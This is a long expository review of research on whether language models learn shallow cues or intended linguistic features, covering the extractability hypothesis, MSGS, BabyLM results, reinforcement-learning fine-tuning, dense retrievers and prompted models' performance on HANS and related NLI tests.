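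## Can the ease of extracting a feature predict which rule a model learns?

A fine-tuned model can represent both a shallow cue and the grammatical feature it ought to use, so finding either one in its representations does not show which it will follow. Lovering and colleagues therefore compared the two, hypothesising that a model's choice depends on how easily it can extract the grammatical feature relative to the shallow cue, and on how often the training data contradict the cue. If so, the probing results and the HANS results need not conflict. BERT could represent syntax well and still rely on words shared between the two sentences, because shared words were easier to detect and seldom led to a wrong answer in training.

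### Two features and four kinds of example

The target feature determines the correct label in every example. The spurious feature often occurs with the target in training but does not determine the label.

In one of Lovering and colleagues' tasks, a model has to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Words like "ever" are acceptable only in certain contexts, such as after "no" in "No girl ever played". The target feature is whether "ever" stands in a suitable context. The spurious feature is whether "no" or "not" occurs anywhere in the sentence. Combining the two features gives four kinds of example:

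| Kind | Target feature | Spurious feature | Example | Grammatical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | yes | No student who was wrong ever resigned | yes |
| Neither | no | no | The student who was wrong ever resigned | no |
| Spurious-only | no | yes | The student who was not wrong ever resigned | no |
| Target-only | yes | no | Few students ever resigned | yes |

The last sentence is an added illustration. Lovering and colleagues found target-only sentences hard to generate and left them out of their grammar experiments.

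Their training sets start with equal numbers of "both" and "neither" examples, on which either feature predicts every label. They then replace some of these with spurious-only examples. The share of spurious-only examples in the training set, called the spurious-only rate, measures the evidence against the spurious feature. The spurious-only error is the share of spurious-only test examples that the model gets wrong, which is 100% for a model that follows the spurious feature.

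The spurious-only rate matters because it determines how much a model can still reduce its loss after it has learned the spurious feature. If a model starts by predicting from label frequencies alone, learning the spurious feature removes about 99% of its loss at a rate of 0.1%, about 76% at 5%, and only about 15% at 50%.

To measure how easy a feature is to extract, Lovering and colleagues used description length, so fewer bits mean that a feature is easier to extract. The relative extractability of the target is

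MDL(*s*) / MDL(*t*)

where *s* is the spurious feature and *t* the target. A ratio above 1 means that the target is easier to extract.

### Sequences of numbers

Lovering and colleagues first used artificial data, in which they could separate the features completely. They trained a small recurrent network, without pretraining, to classify sequences of ten numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, using 200,000 examples. The spurious feature was always whether the sequence contained the number 2.

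| Target feature | Example | MDL(*s*), kilobits | MDL(*t*), kilobits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.36 | 0.29 | about 1.3 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 5 5 11 12 2 | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.0024 |
| Has the same number twice in a row | 11 12 3 3 2 | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.0015 |
| First and last numbers are equal | 7 2 11 12 7 | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.0009 |

A spurious-only rate of 0.1% was enough for the network to reach zero error when the target was the presence of a 1. But when the target was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the network kept making errors even with a large share of training examples contradicting the spurious feature.

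The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the comparison is between one easy target and three very hard ones, with no ratios between 0.0024 and 1.3. The description lengths of the hard targets are also unreliable. Two of the figures in the table exceed the 200 kilobits needed to send 200,000 yes-or-no labels without any model. Lovering and colleagues explain that the classifiers overfitted the small first blocks of data and then made confident mistakes on the next ones.

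The artificial data also showed that the design was ambiguous, because no training example contains the target without the other feature. The rule "answer yes if both features are present" therefore fits the training sets as well as the rule "answer yes if the target is present". For every target, the networks eventually did well on test examples with both features. On examples with the target alone, they quickly reached zero error when the target was the presence of a 1, but not when it was harder to extract.

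### Twenty grammar datasets

For the main experiment, Lovering and colleagues generated English sentences from simple grammars. Seven datasets tested subject-verb agreement and four tested words like "ever". The other nine tested sentences with a missing object, such as "I know what you recognized", which is grammatical, and "I know that you recognized", which is not. The spurious features included sentence length, the presence of particular words, the tense of the main verb and whether nouns were singular. In one agreement dataset, the noun just before the verb was singular in every grammatical sentence, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". The same sentence with "wounds" was a spurious-only example.

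Some spurious features were much easier to extract than the target feature, and others were much harder. In one missing-object dataset, BERT needed 443 bits for the target and 28 for sentence length, a spurious-to-target ratio of 0.06. In another, it needed 299 bits for the target and 3,421 for whether the nouns were singular, a ratio of 11.

Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, a Google model that normally produces its answers as text. For comparison, they trained a recurrent network on GloVe word vectors. Each training set had 2,000 sentences, and they varied the spurious-only rate across seven values from 0% to 50%. For each dataset, they measured the amount of evidence a model needed as the lowest rate at which its F-score, a measure of accuracy that is 1 for a perfect classifier, exceeded 0.99.

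The table shows the rank correlation between this amount and three measures of extractability. A negative correlation means a model needed less evidence when the measure was higher.

| Model | Ratio MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*) | MDL(*s*) alone | MDL(*t*) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
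| Network with GloVe vectors | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |

The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. When this relative ease of extraction was high, they learned the target even from training data with no counterexamples. T5 generally needed more evidence than the other pretrained models, possibly because Lovering and colleagues replaced its usual text output with a classifier.

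With only 20 datasets, the correlations are imprecise. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are −0.93 to −0.59 for BERT and −0.77 to −0.07 for GPT-2, and the datasets are not fully independent because many share the same grammar. When Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by the area under the loss curve instead of description length, the correlations for the pretrained models were still between −0.56 and −0.81. The correlation disappeared (0.02) for the GloVe network, which could solve only about half of the tasks.

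For RoBERTa and GPT-2, the difficulty of extracting the spurious feature alone predicts the outcome almost as well as the ratio does, and the difficulty of extracting the target feature predicts almost nothing. Probes for syntax measure how well a model represents the target, so these results give little direct evidence that a model relies on syntax more when it represents syntax better. They mostly show that a cue does less harm when it is hard to detect. The choice of datasets may explain why the target's difficulty predicts so little. In BERT, the description length of the target varied by a factor of about 5 and that of the spurious feature by almost 300, so the spurious feature largely determined the ratio.

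### Applying the result to HANS

Lovering and colleagues took their motivation from HANS but did not measure the ratio for NLI. McCoy and colleagues' counts make it possible to estimate the other half of the explanation, the amount of evidence. If full word overlap is the spurious feature, the 261 MNLI pairs that contradict it are the spurious-only examples, and the rate is

261 / 392,702 ≈ 0.07%

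This is below 0.1%, the lowest nonzero rate in Lovering and colleagues' experiments. At low rates, their models usually followed the spurious feature if it was much easier to extract than the target.

The comparison is less straightforward than it looks. In a set of 2,000 sentences, 0.1% is only two sentences, whereas MNLI has 261 counterexamples. The spurious feature is also far rarer in MNLI, where 0.6% of pairs have full overlap, than in the experiments, where about half of the sentences have the spurious feature. One can instead ask how often the feature misleads when it is present. In MNLI, it does so in 261 of 2,419 cases, or 10.8%. In the experiments, at a spurious-only rate of *r*, this share is

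2*r* / (1 + *r*)

The share reaches 10.8% when *r* is about 5.7%. Excluding the 133 counterexamples that a model can handle by noticing a negation lowers the equivalent rate to about 3%. The two ways of counting therefore put MNLI at very different points on the same scale, and the evidence looks negligible only under the first.

Some HANS results fit the hypothesis better than this calculation does. RoBERTa did better than BERT on the non-entailed overlap pairs after training on the same MNLI data. A few hundred added sentences taught BERT to handle swapped subjects and objects but not passives. Differences in extractability could explain both results, but researchers would need the description lengths of these features in each model to test this.

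### Is extractability more than learning speed?

Lovering and colleagues measured the description length of a target feature in the grammar datasets by fine-tuning the whole model to distinguish "both" examples from spurious-only ones, whereas ordinary probes keep the model's weights frozen. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned the same model on data that included these two kinds of example and tested whether it could distinguish them. The measurement and the outcome are therefore closely related, and the correlation may partly show that a model learns the same things quickly in both settings.

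The result is still informative because the two features compete in the main experiment but not in the measurement, and a model might not prefer the feature it would learn faster in isolation. But the result is weaker evidence about ordinary probing, since a feature could be hard for a probe to read from a frozen representation and still be quick to learn once the model's own weights can change. The Bayesian measure from Immer and colleagues might provide a cleaner test. They used it to compare representations on one property, but it could also be used to compare two properties in one frozen representation.

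Measuring the target by comparing "both" with spurious-only examples was a substitute for the more direct method of comparing target-only with "neither" examples. On the number sequences, where either method could be used, the two ranked the four targets in the same order, but the direct method gave 607 kilobits instead of 398 for the hardest target.

Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to learn one rule over another. Some other property of a dataset, such as how much its sentences vary, could affect both the description length and the evidence needed. They suggest testing this by making a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning, for example by first training the model to parse sentences. If the model then needed fewer counterexamples, that would support a causal link.

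The grammar datasets contain no target-only examples, even for testing, so the ambiguity about such examples remains. A model with a perfect score may have learned to accept a sentence only if both features are present. Such a model would classify every sentence in the first three rows of the table of examples correctly but reject "Few students ever resigned".

Real tasks also involve more than two features. An NLI model can combine word overlap, negation, sentence length and many individual words, while entailment itself depends on syntax, word meanings and knowledge of the world. To calculate the ratio, a researcher must name both features and have examples that separate them, so the method cannot reveal a cue that nobody has thought of.

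Even so, the comparison offers a better standard for judging probes than the usual one, which was whether a probe could recover a property better than some baseline. Lovering and colleagues propose that a model encodes a linguistic feature well enough if that feature is as available to the model as surface features of the text are. By this standard, a probe's 90% accuracy on semantic roles means little without a comparable figure for word overlap.

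### Representing a feature and preferring it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, studied the same kind of conflict from another direction. They asked how much pretraining a model needs before it prefers a linguistic feature to a surface feature when the training data support both equally. For this purpose they built MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set), which pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features to make 20 ambiguous classification tasks. These are the linguistic features:

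| Linguistic feature | Sentence with the feature | Sentence without it |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular past-tense verb | The cats slept | The cats meow |
| Adjective | Lincoln was tall | Lincoln was president |
| Control construction | Sue is eager to sleep | Sue is likely to sleep |
| Main verb ends in "-ing" | Cats who eat mice are purring | Cats who are eating mice purr |

In the third row, Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who sleeps, but it makes no sense to call Sue herself likely. The surface features are whether the sentence starts with "the", contains "the", has "the" before "a", exceeds a certain length or is in title case, like a headline.

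In one task, every training sentence whose main verb ends in "-ing" also contains "the", and no other training sentence does. A model can therefore learn to classify the sentences by the verb form or by the presence of "the". In the test set, sentences with an "-ing" main verb lack "the" and the others contain it. Warstadt and colleagues generated the test sentences from different templates, so a model could not succeed by recognising a template.

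They scored the models' answers with the Matthews correlation, which they call the linguistic bias score:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the correct "yes" and "no" answers according to the linguistic rule, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. The score is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule. If half of the labels and half of the answers are "yes", the score equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so a score of 0.5 means that 75% of the answers follow the linguistic rule.

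Comparing preferences makes sense only if the model can represent both features. Nine control tasks, one for each feature, check this with unambiguous training data. Warstadt and colleagues left out results where the model scored below 0.7 on one of the relevant controls.

They tested 13 RoBERTa models, 12 of which they had pretrained themselves, three on each of four amounts of text from 1 million to 1 billion words. The other was the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on an estimated 30 billion words. They also used inoculation, replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that contradict the surface rule. In a training set of 10,000 sentences, 0.1% is ten sentences.

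| Words in pretraining | Preference with no counterexamples | Counterexamples at which the linguistic rule starts to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | surface | the shift is incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | surface | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | often linguistic, but still often surface | the shift is already under way at 0% |

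On the control tasks, most models did almost perfectly, including those with little pretraining. However, models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and the control construction. Models could therefore represent the linguistic features long before they preferred them. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining contributes to linguistic preferences mainly by teaching a model which features matter.

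Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis suggests another explanation. A control task shows whether a model can learn a feature from thousands of unambiguous examples, but not how quickly. Two models can both score near 1 even if one needs ten times as many examples. More pretraining may have continued to make the linguistic features easier to extract after the control scores stopped rising, and this alone may explain the preference. Measuring description lengths in the 13 models would help decide between the two explanations.

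The models also differed in more than the amount of text. Warstadt and colleagues considered smaller networks for the smaller datasets, to avoid overfitting. RoBERTa-base, the only model that often showed a linguistic preference, is a single model that other researchers trained on a wider range of text. The evidence that preferences change with pretraining is strong, because the models Warstadt and colleagues trained themselves also needed fewer counterexamples as the amount of text grew. It is much less certain that the linguistic preference begins somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

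The preferences also depended heavily on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length in favour of the linguistic rule, even with no counterexamples, but they strongly preferred title case to the linguistic features. When title case competed with irregular verbs, RoBERTa-base switched to the linguistic rule once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 1%. RoBERTa-base usually ignored the word "the" in favour of a linguistic feature, even where "the" predicted every training label.

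### The same test on small and very large models

MSGS later became part of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first round, held in 2023. Participants could use at most 10 million or 100 million words, depending on the track. The organisers kept MSGS secret until two weeks before the deadline for results so participants could not tune their models to it.

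The headline MSGS scores from this round are a misleading measure of preference. *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023) explains that they average six ambiguous tasks with five unambiguous ones, on which most good models score highly. The table shows the two averages separately.

| Model | Text in pretraining | Headline score, all 11 tasks | Linguistic bias score, 6 ambiguous tasks |
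|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 2 trillion tokens | 0.26 | −0.24 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion words | 0.24 | −0.37 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| Boot-BERT | 100 million words | 0.28 | −0.22 |
| OPT-125M (organisers' baseline) | 100 million words | 0.13 | −0.39 |

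Llama 2, a large model from Meta, was trained on far more text than the others but still preferred surface features on average. Three models trained on 100 million words scored higher, and two of them preferred linguistic features on average. This is evidence against the idea that the amount of pretraining text determines the preference. Repetition might explain the result. ELC-BERT's training made more than 450 passes over the 100 million words, and Contextualizer's developers recombined pieces of the same text to make as many training samples as a 4-billion-word corpus would provide. But repetition is not enough by itself, because Boot-BERT also went through many passes and has nearly the same architecture as ELC-BERT, yet it preferred surface features on average.

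RoBERTa-base's score of −0.37 also seems to contradict the original MSGS results. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. The six BabyLM tasks use only two surface features, the presence of "the" and its position relative to "a". They leave out sentence length, which models seldom prefer, and irregular verbs, which *More Room for Language* (2024) describes as the easiest of the linguistic features to detect.

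Averaging over tasks also hides opposite preferences. Llama 2 scored 0.93 when the control construction competed with the presence of "the", and −0.96 when the form of the main verb competed with the order of "the" and "a". ELC-BERT with 100 million words scored −0.51 and 0.97 on the same two tasks. Neither model has a general preference for grammar or for surface features, so a single bias score describes them poorly. This supports Lovering and colleagues' decision to compare specific pairs of features.

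According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), later rounds of the challenge dropped MSGS. Since the third round, the organisers have also limited training to ten passes over the data, which rules out ELC-BERT's method.

### Training with rewards

All of these experiments used fine-tuning on labelled examples. Developers also fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of text that earn a high numerical reward. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis in this setting.

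The researchers gave GPT-2 the beginnings of film reviews and had it continue them. A second model, trained to recognise sentiment, rewarded GPT-2 for positive text if the prompt had the target feature and for negative text if it didn't. In one task, the researchers put a rating in front of each review. The target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

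When the training prompts contained no evidence against the spurious feature, GPT-2 received higher rewards on spurious-only and target-only test prompts in tasks with a higher ratio MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*). It also needed fewer counterexamples in those tasks. When the target features were the easiest to extract, it received high rewards on spurious-only prompts even without counterexamples in training. GPT-2 needed a spurious-only rate of 1% in a task based on the words "film" and "movie", 5% in the rating task, and 50% in a task that required counting spaces.

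Counterexamples raised the reward on target-only prompts in the rating task but not in most of the other tasks. Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may have learned to treat the three kinds of training prompt separately, without learning that only the target feature mattered. The number sequences had the same ambiguity, and here the test data show that it had practical consequences. A model can stop making the mistake that the counterexamples target and still not follow the intended rule.

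In the space-counting task, GPT-2's reward on prompts with both features fell sharply when the spurious-only rate was high. At such rates, most training prompts called for negative text, and GPT-2 may have learned to write it regardless of the prompt. A better score on spurious-only prompts can therefore come from a new bias, as when BERT improved on HANS partly by answering "non-entailment" more often.

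Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which GPT-2 failed on prompts with neither feature, because they judged that training had not worked. They also inserted artificial features into the prompts and tested one pair of features at a time. Their results make it plausible that the bias towards extractable features extends to reinforcement learning, but they are weak evidence about training much larger models with human feedback, where the reward depends on many features at once.

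### Extractability in search systems

A dense retriever turns queries and documents into vectors and returns the documents whose vectors best match the query's. Contriever, a widely used dense retriever, starts as BERT and then learns to give similar vectors to passages from the same document. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 25 versions of Contriever, each from a separately pretrained BERT model. They measured how easily a probe could extract a person's gender and occupation from the vector of a biography. Unlike Lovering and colleagues, they probed the vectors produced by the trained retrievers.

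Gender and occupation were both easier to extract from the retrievers than from the BERT models. Gender was easier to extract than occupation in both, but the gap was relatively smaller in the retrievers. By Lovering and colleagues' reasoning, the retrievers should be somewhat less likely to use gender as a shortcut, for instance by looking for words that indicate men in order to find mathematicians.

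On most of 14 search benchmarks, extractability was largely unrelated to how well a retriever performed. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues then selected questions that specify a gender, such as "Who was the first female prime minister of Finland?" Retrievers from which gender was easier to extract did clearly better on these questions, but not on questions about people that did not specify a gender. Removing gender information from the vectors with INLP, the projection method behind amnesic probing, lowered performance by about 5 points on the gendered questions and did not change it on the others.

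This is better evidence than a correlation alone that a model uses a feature, because general damage to the vectors should have affected both groups of questions. It may also explain why extractability often fails to predict benchmark scores. Most questions in a broad benchmark do not require any given feature, so the average score hides differences in how well models represent it.

The retrievers did worse on questions about women than on questions about men. Removing easily extracted gender information, which had seemed a likely cause, lowered performance on both groups by about the same amount and left the gap unchanged. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the documents or the questions, for example from less informative articles about women. INLP removes only information that a linear classifier can use, so the vectors could still contain gender in another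 form. Still, the result is a reason not to infer the cause of a bias from extractability alone.

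## Do prompted language models still rely on these heuristics?

BERT and the other models in the original HANS experiment were trained for NLI on MNLI, where about nine in ten pairs with full word overlap are labelled "entailment". Today, people mostly prompt large language models instead, describing the task in words without changing the model's weights. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instructions and the question, while a few-shot prompt also contains some solved examples. If a prompted model still treats shared words as a sign of entailment, it must have learned to do so in pretraining, in later training (which may include NLI datasets) or from the examples in the prompt.

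### HANS scores from 2022 to 2024

A model with 530 billion parameters still did poorly on HANS without examples in its prompt. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* reports that the 2022 model, MT-NLG, scored 51.6% with a zero-shot prompt. Its score rose to 60.0% and then to 73.2% as the prompt included more examples. These are overall scores, so a model that always answered "entailment" would have done about as well as MT-NLG did without examples.

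Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, scored the two labels separately. They gave each model eight examples from MNLI and tested it on 600 HANS pairs, 100 for each combination of heuristic and label. They also tried chain-of-thought prompts, whose examples give the reasoning before the answer.

| Model | No chain of thought: entailed | No chain of thought: not entailed | Chain of thought: entailed | Chain of thought: not entailed |
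|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56% | 82% | 99% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92% | 81% | 97% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72% | 91% | 97% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 97% | 70% | 100% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 39% | 8% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 64% | 97% | 58% |
| PaLM | 98% | 60% | 99% | 55% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100% | 39% | 100% | 46% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 94% | 68% | 98% | 51% |
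| CodeLlama (34B) | 89% | 69% | 68% | 79% |

Without chain of thought, all of these models did far better on the non-entailed pairs than fine-tuned BERT, which got about 12% right in the original experiment, but most still leaned towards "entailment". Mueller and colleagues conclude that chain of thought can make models rely more on the heuristics. GPT-3, for example, fell from 82% to 2%. The average over the two labels also fell for nine of the ten models, so most of them got worse at telling the pairs apart and didn't just change their default answer. GPT-4's drop is small enough to be chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8% and 9% on the two labels, which a preference for one label cannot explain, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer.

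In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported results for each heuristic. Their few-shot prompts contained three MNLI examples. They also told the model to reason step by step before answering, with and without examples. The step-by-step results below are for prompts without examples.

| Model | Prompt | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
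|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | zero-shot | 97% | 96% | 97% | 100% | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | few-shot | 97% | 91% | 94% | 99% | 71% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | step by step | 94% | 98% | 96% | 100% | 61% | 94% |
| Gemini Pro | zero-shot | 81% | 89% | 78% | 98% | 49% | 47% |
| Gemini Pro | few-shot | 95% | 94% | 96% | 93% | 37% | 30% |
| Gemini Pro | step by step | 68% | 66% | 75% | 95% | 56% | 59% |
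| GPT-3.5 Turbo | zero-shot | 70% | 59% | 68% | 84% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | few-shot | 93% | 91% | 97% | 39% | 23% | 9% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | zero-shot | 67% | 62% | 78% | 41% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | few-shot | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | zero-shot | 94% | 100% | 84% | 97% | 40% | 11% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | step by step | 79% | 94% | 49% | 99% | 58% | 72% |

GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 almost never mislabelled a hypothesis as entailed when it only rearranged the premise's words. BERT had scored 0% on pairs of this kind in which the subject and object were swapped. The three newer models made more errors when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise. Gemini Pro, for example, classified "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" as entailing "The professor recommended the bankers", with the explanation that the two statements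 were "syntactically identical".

Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. Yuan and colleagues count it as a logical fallacy to infer "The judge knew the lawyer" from "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor". HANS also labels this pair as non-entailment, but many readers would find the inference reasonable. Scores for each construction would show how much of GPT-4's 26% error rate on subsequence pairs comes from cases like this.

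The two studies' results for GPT-4 also differ by more than 20 points. GPT-4 got 64% of the non-entailed pairs right with Mueller and colleagues' eight MNLI examples, and about 88% on average with Yuan and colleagues' three. The prompts differed, and the versions of GPT-4 may have too. A prompted model's HANS score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### What three examples can do

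A few MNLI examples in the prompt can push a model strongly towards answering "entailment". With three examples, Llama 2's accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs fell to between 2% and 4%, as low as that of models trained on all of MNLI. Its accuracy on MNLI itself stayed at 58%, so testing on MNLI alone would not have revealed the drop. But its zero-shot accuracy on HANS, averaged over the two labels, was already only 54% to 58%, so the examples mostly replaced inconsistent guesses with a single answer.

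GPT-3.5 Turbo lost some real ability, since its average on the overlap pairs fell from 77% to 66%. Yuan and colleagues then replaced the MNLI examples with examples from the diagnostic sets. They conclude that this works better than MNLI examples but worse than no examples. Their HANS results contradict the second part of that conclusion. With HANS examples instead of none, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average rose from 77% to 88% on overlap pairs, from 58% to 69% on subsequence pairs and from 54% to 59% on constituent pairs.

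Averaging over labels also weakens the evidence for step-by-step prompts, which Yuan and colleagues recommend as a remedy. One of their main illustrations is the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which gained 41 points on non-entailed constituent pairs but lost 42 on entailed ones, so it had only become less inclined to answer "entailment". Llama 3 did improve on constituent pairs, with its average rising from 48% to 60%. GPT-4 improved on constituent pairs but got worse on subsequence pairs. Whether step-by-step prompting helps seems to depend on the model, the construction and the wording of the prompt.

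In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested base models, which have had no further training as assistants, including Llama 3.1 with up to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on HANS was poor with no examples in the prompt, rose sharply with one, and levelled off at around ten. Larger models did better, whereas Yuan and colleagues had found that larger Llama chat models sometimes did worse on the non-entailed pairs. Madaan and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether the larger models improved on the entailed pairs, the non-entailed pairs or both.

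### Which feature do models take from ambiguous examples?

A handful of examples nearly always fits more than one rule. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, used this to measure which features GPT-3 models prefer. Their method resembles the ambiguous training sets of MSGS, but with 16 examples in a prompt instead of thousands in fine-tuning:

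1. Choose two features, such as entailment and full word overlap.
2. Build a prompt in which both features predict every label. All eight examples labelled 1 are entailed and have full overlap, and all eight labelled 0 have neither property. The labels are bare digits, so they give no hint about the task.
3. Test the model on 1,200 new cases in which the features disagree, and record how often its answer follows each one.

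The two shares add up to 100%, and 50% means no preference. On MNLI, the original GPT-3 (davinci) tended to follow shallow features such as overlap. A later version, text-davinci-002, which was further trained to follow requests (instruction tuning), tended to follow entailment instead. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed it to similar tasks. The two versions also had different pretraining data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

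Stating which feature to use helped the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 much more than the original. Averaged over the tasks other than sentiment analysis, the original followed the intended feature in 39.5% of cases, and an explicit instruction added only 1.6 points. The instruction-tuned version started at 59.1% and gained 12.2 points. Replacing some of the ambiguous examples with ones that contradicted the other feature added 12.9 points for the original and 9.4 for the tuned version. A model can therefore still follow a cue in many cases when the prompt contains clear evidence against it.

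Mueller and colleagues found similar differences in a task that involved turning statements into questions. Their eight examples fitted two rules: moving the main auxiliary verb to the front, or moving whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", where the correct question begins with "Haven't". Models with more computer code in their pretraining data followed the main-auxiliary rule more often, perhaps because code is full of nested structure. These models had no clear advantage on HANS.

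### Models from 2025 and 2026

There appear to be no published HANS scores, split by label, for prompted models released in 2025 or 2026. This includes reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before they answer. The closest evidence concerns the cues in MNLI's hypotheses. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all nouns from NLI pairs and measured how much of its performance a model kept:

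*R* = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on a three-label task, where chance is 33%, has an *R* of about 65. The researchers compared MNLI with ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models.

They also wrote new items that no model could have seen. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, and two other language models wrote the hypotheses. These models followed MNLI's instructions for 168 items, and for another 148 they had to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The last two columns show the results with only nouns and verbs kept, which removes words like "not" and "never".

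| Model | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | New MNLI-style items, no nouns | New cue-free items, no nouns | New MNLI-style items, only nouns and verbs | New cue-free items, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
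| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | | |

Every model kept more of its performance on the MNLI-style items when the nouns were missing. Every model tested lost that advantage when the cue words were missing too. Modern models can therefore exploit the cues that crowdworkers left in MNLI, even in items they have never seen. Some of the gaps are small, and the hypotheses without cues were also longer, but the reversal is hard to explain without the cues.

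This is weaker evidence about what models do with complete sentences. When the nouns are removed and the hypothesis contains "never", "contradiction" is a sensible guess for anyone. With complete sentences, all eight models got 93% to 98% of the cue-free items right, so they did not need the cues. These items were fairly easy, since Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only those on which volunteers agreed with the intended label. The instructions also targeted only cues in the hypothesis, so the results provide little evidence about word overlap.

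Grok 4.7, the only reasoning model tested, kept nearly as much of its performance on ANLI as on MNLI. Its test covered only 400 items per task, and one model is too few to tell whether reasoning explains this result.

Part of the apparent damage came from a change in default answers. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items, and its *R* would be only 22 if calculated from raw accuracy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score over all items before choosing the highest-scoring label. The same correction would be useful on HANS, where a prompt can easily make a model favour "entailment".

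### Answering from memory instead of the premise

Large models have learned many facts, which gives them a shortcut that does not depend on wording. Given the premise "Some tourists visited Lyon" and the hypothesis "Paris is the capital of France", a model could answer "entailment" because the hypothesis is true. In 2023, Nick McKenna and colleagues studied a form of this problem called attestation bias, in which a model's answer depends on whether its training data attested the hypothesis. A diagnostic set for this bias needs true hypotheses that do not follow from their premises, and false ones that do.

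The syllogism "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid, but its conclusion is false. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares the answers of 14 models with the validity of each argument and the believability of its conclusion. On average, the answers matched validity 81.7% of the time and believability 56.2%. Six models matched validity in over 95% of cases. Two small Llama 3.2 models matched believability more often than validity.

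If a model judges only validity, its answers will match believability as often as validity and believability agree. GPT-OSS-20B scored 99.5% on validity and 51.6% on believability, almost exactly what we would expect if it ignored whether conclusions were believable. The paper instead interprets the best models' low believability scores as a struggle with plausibility.

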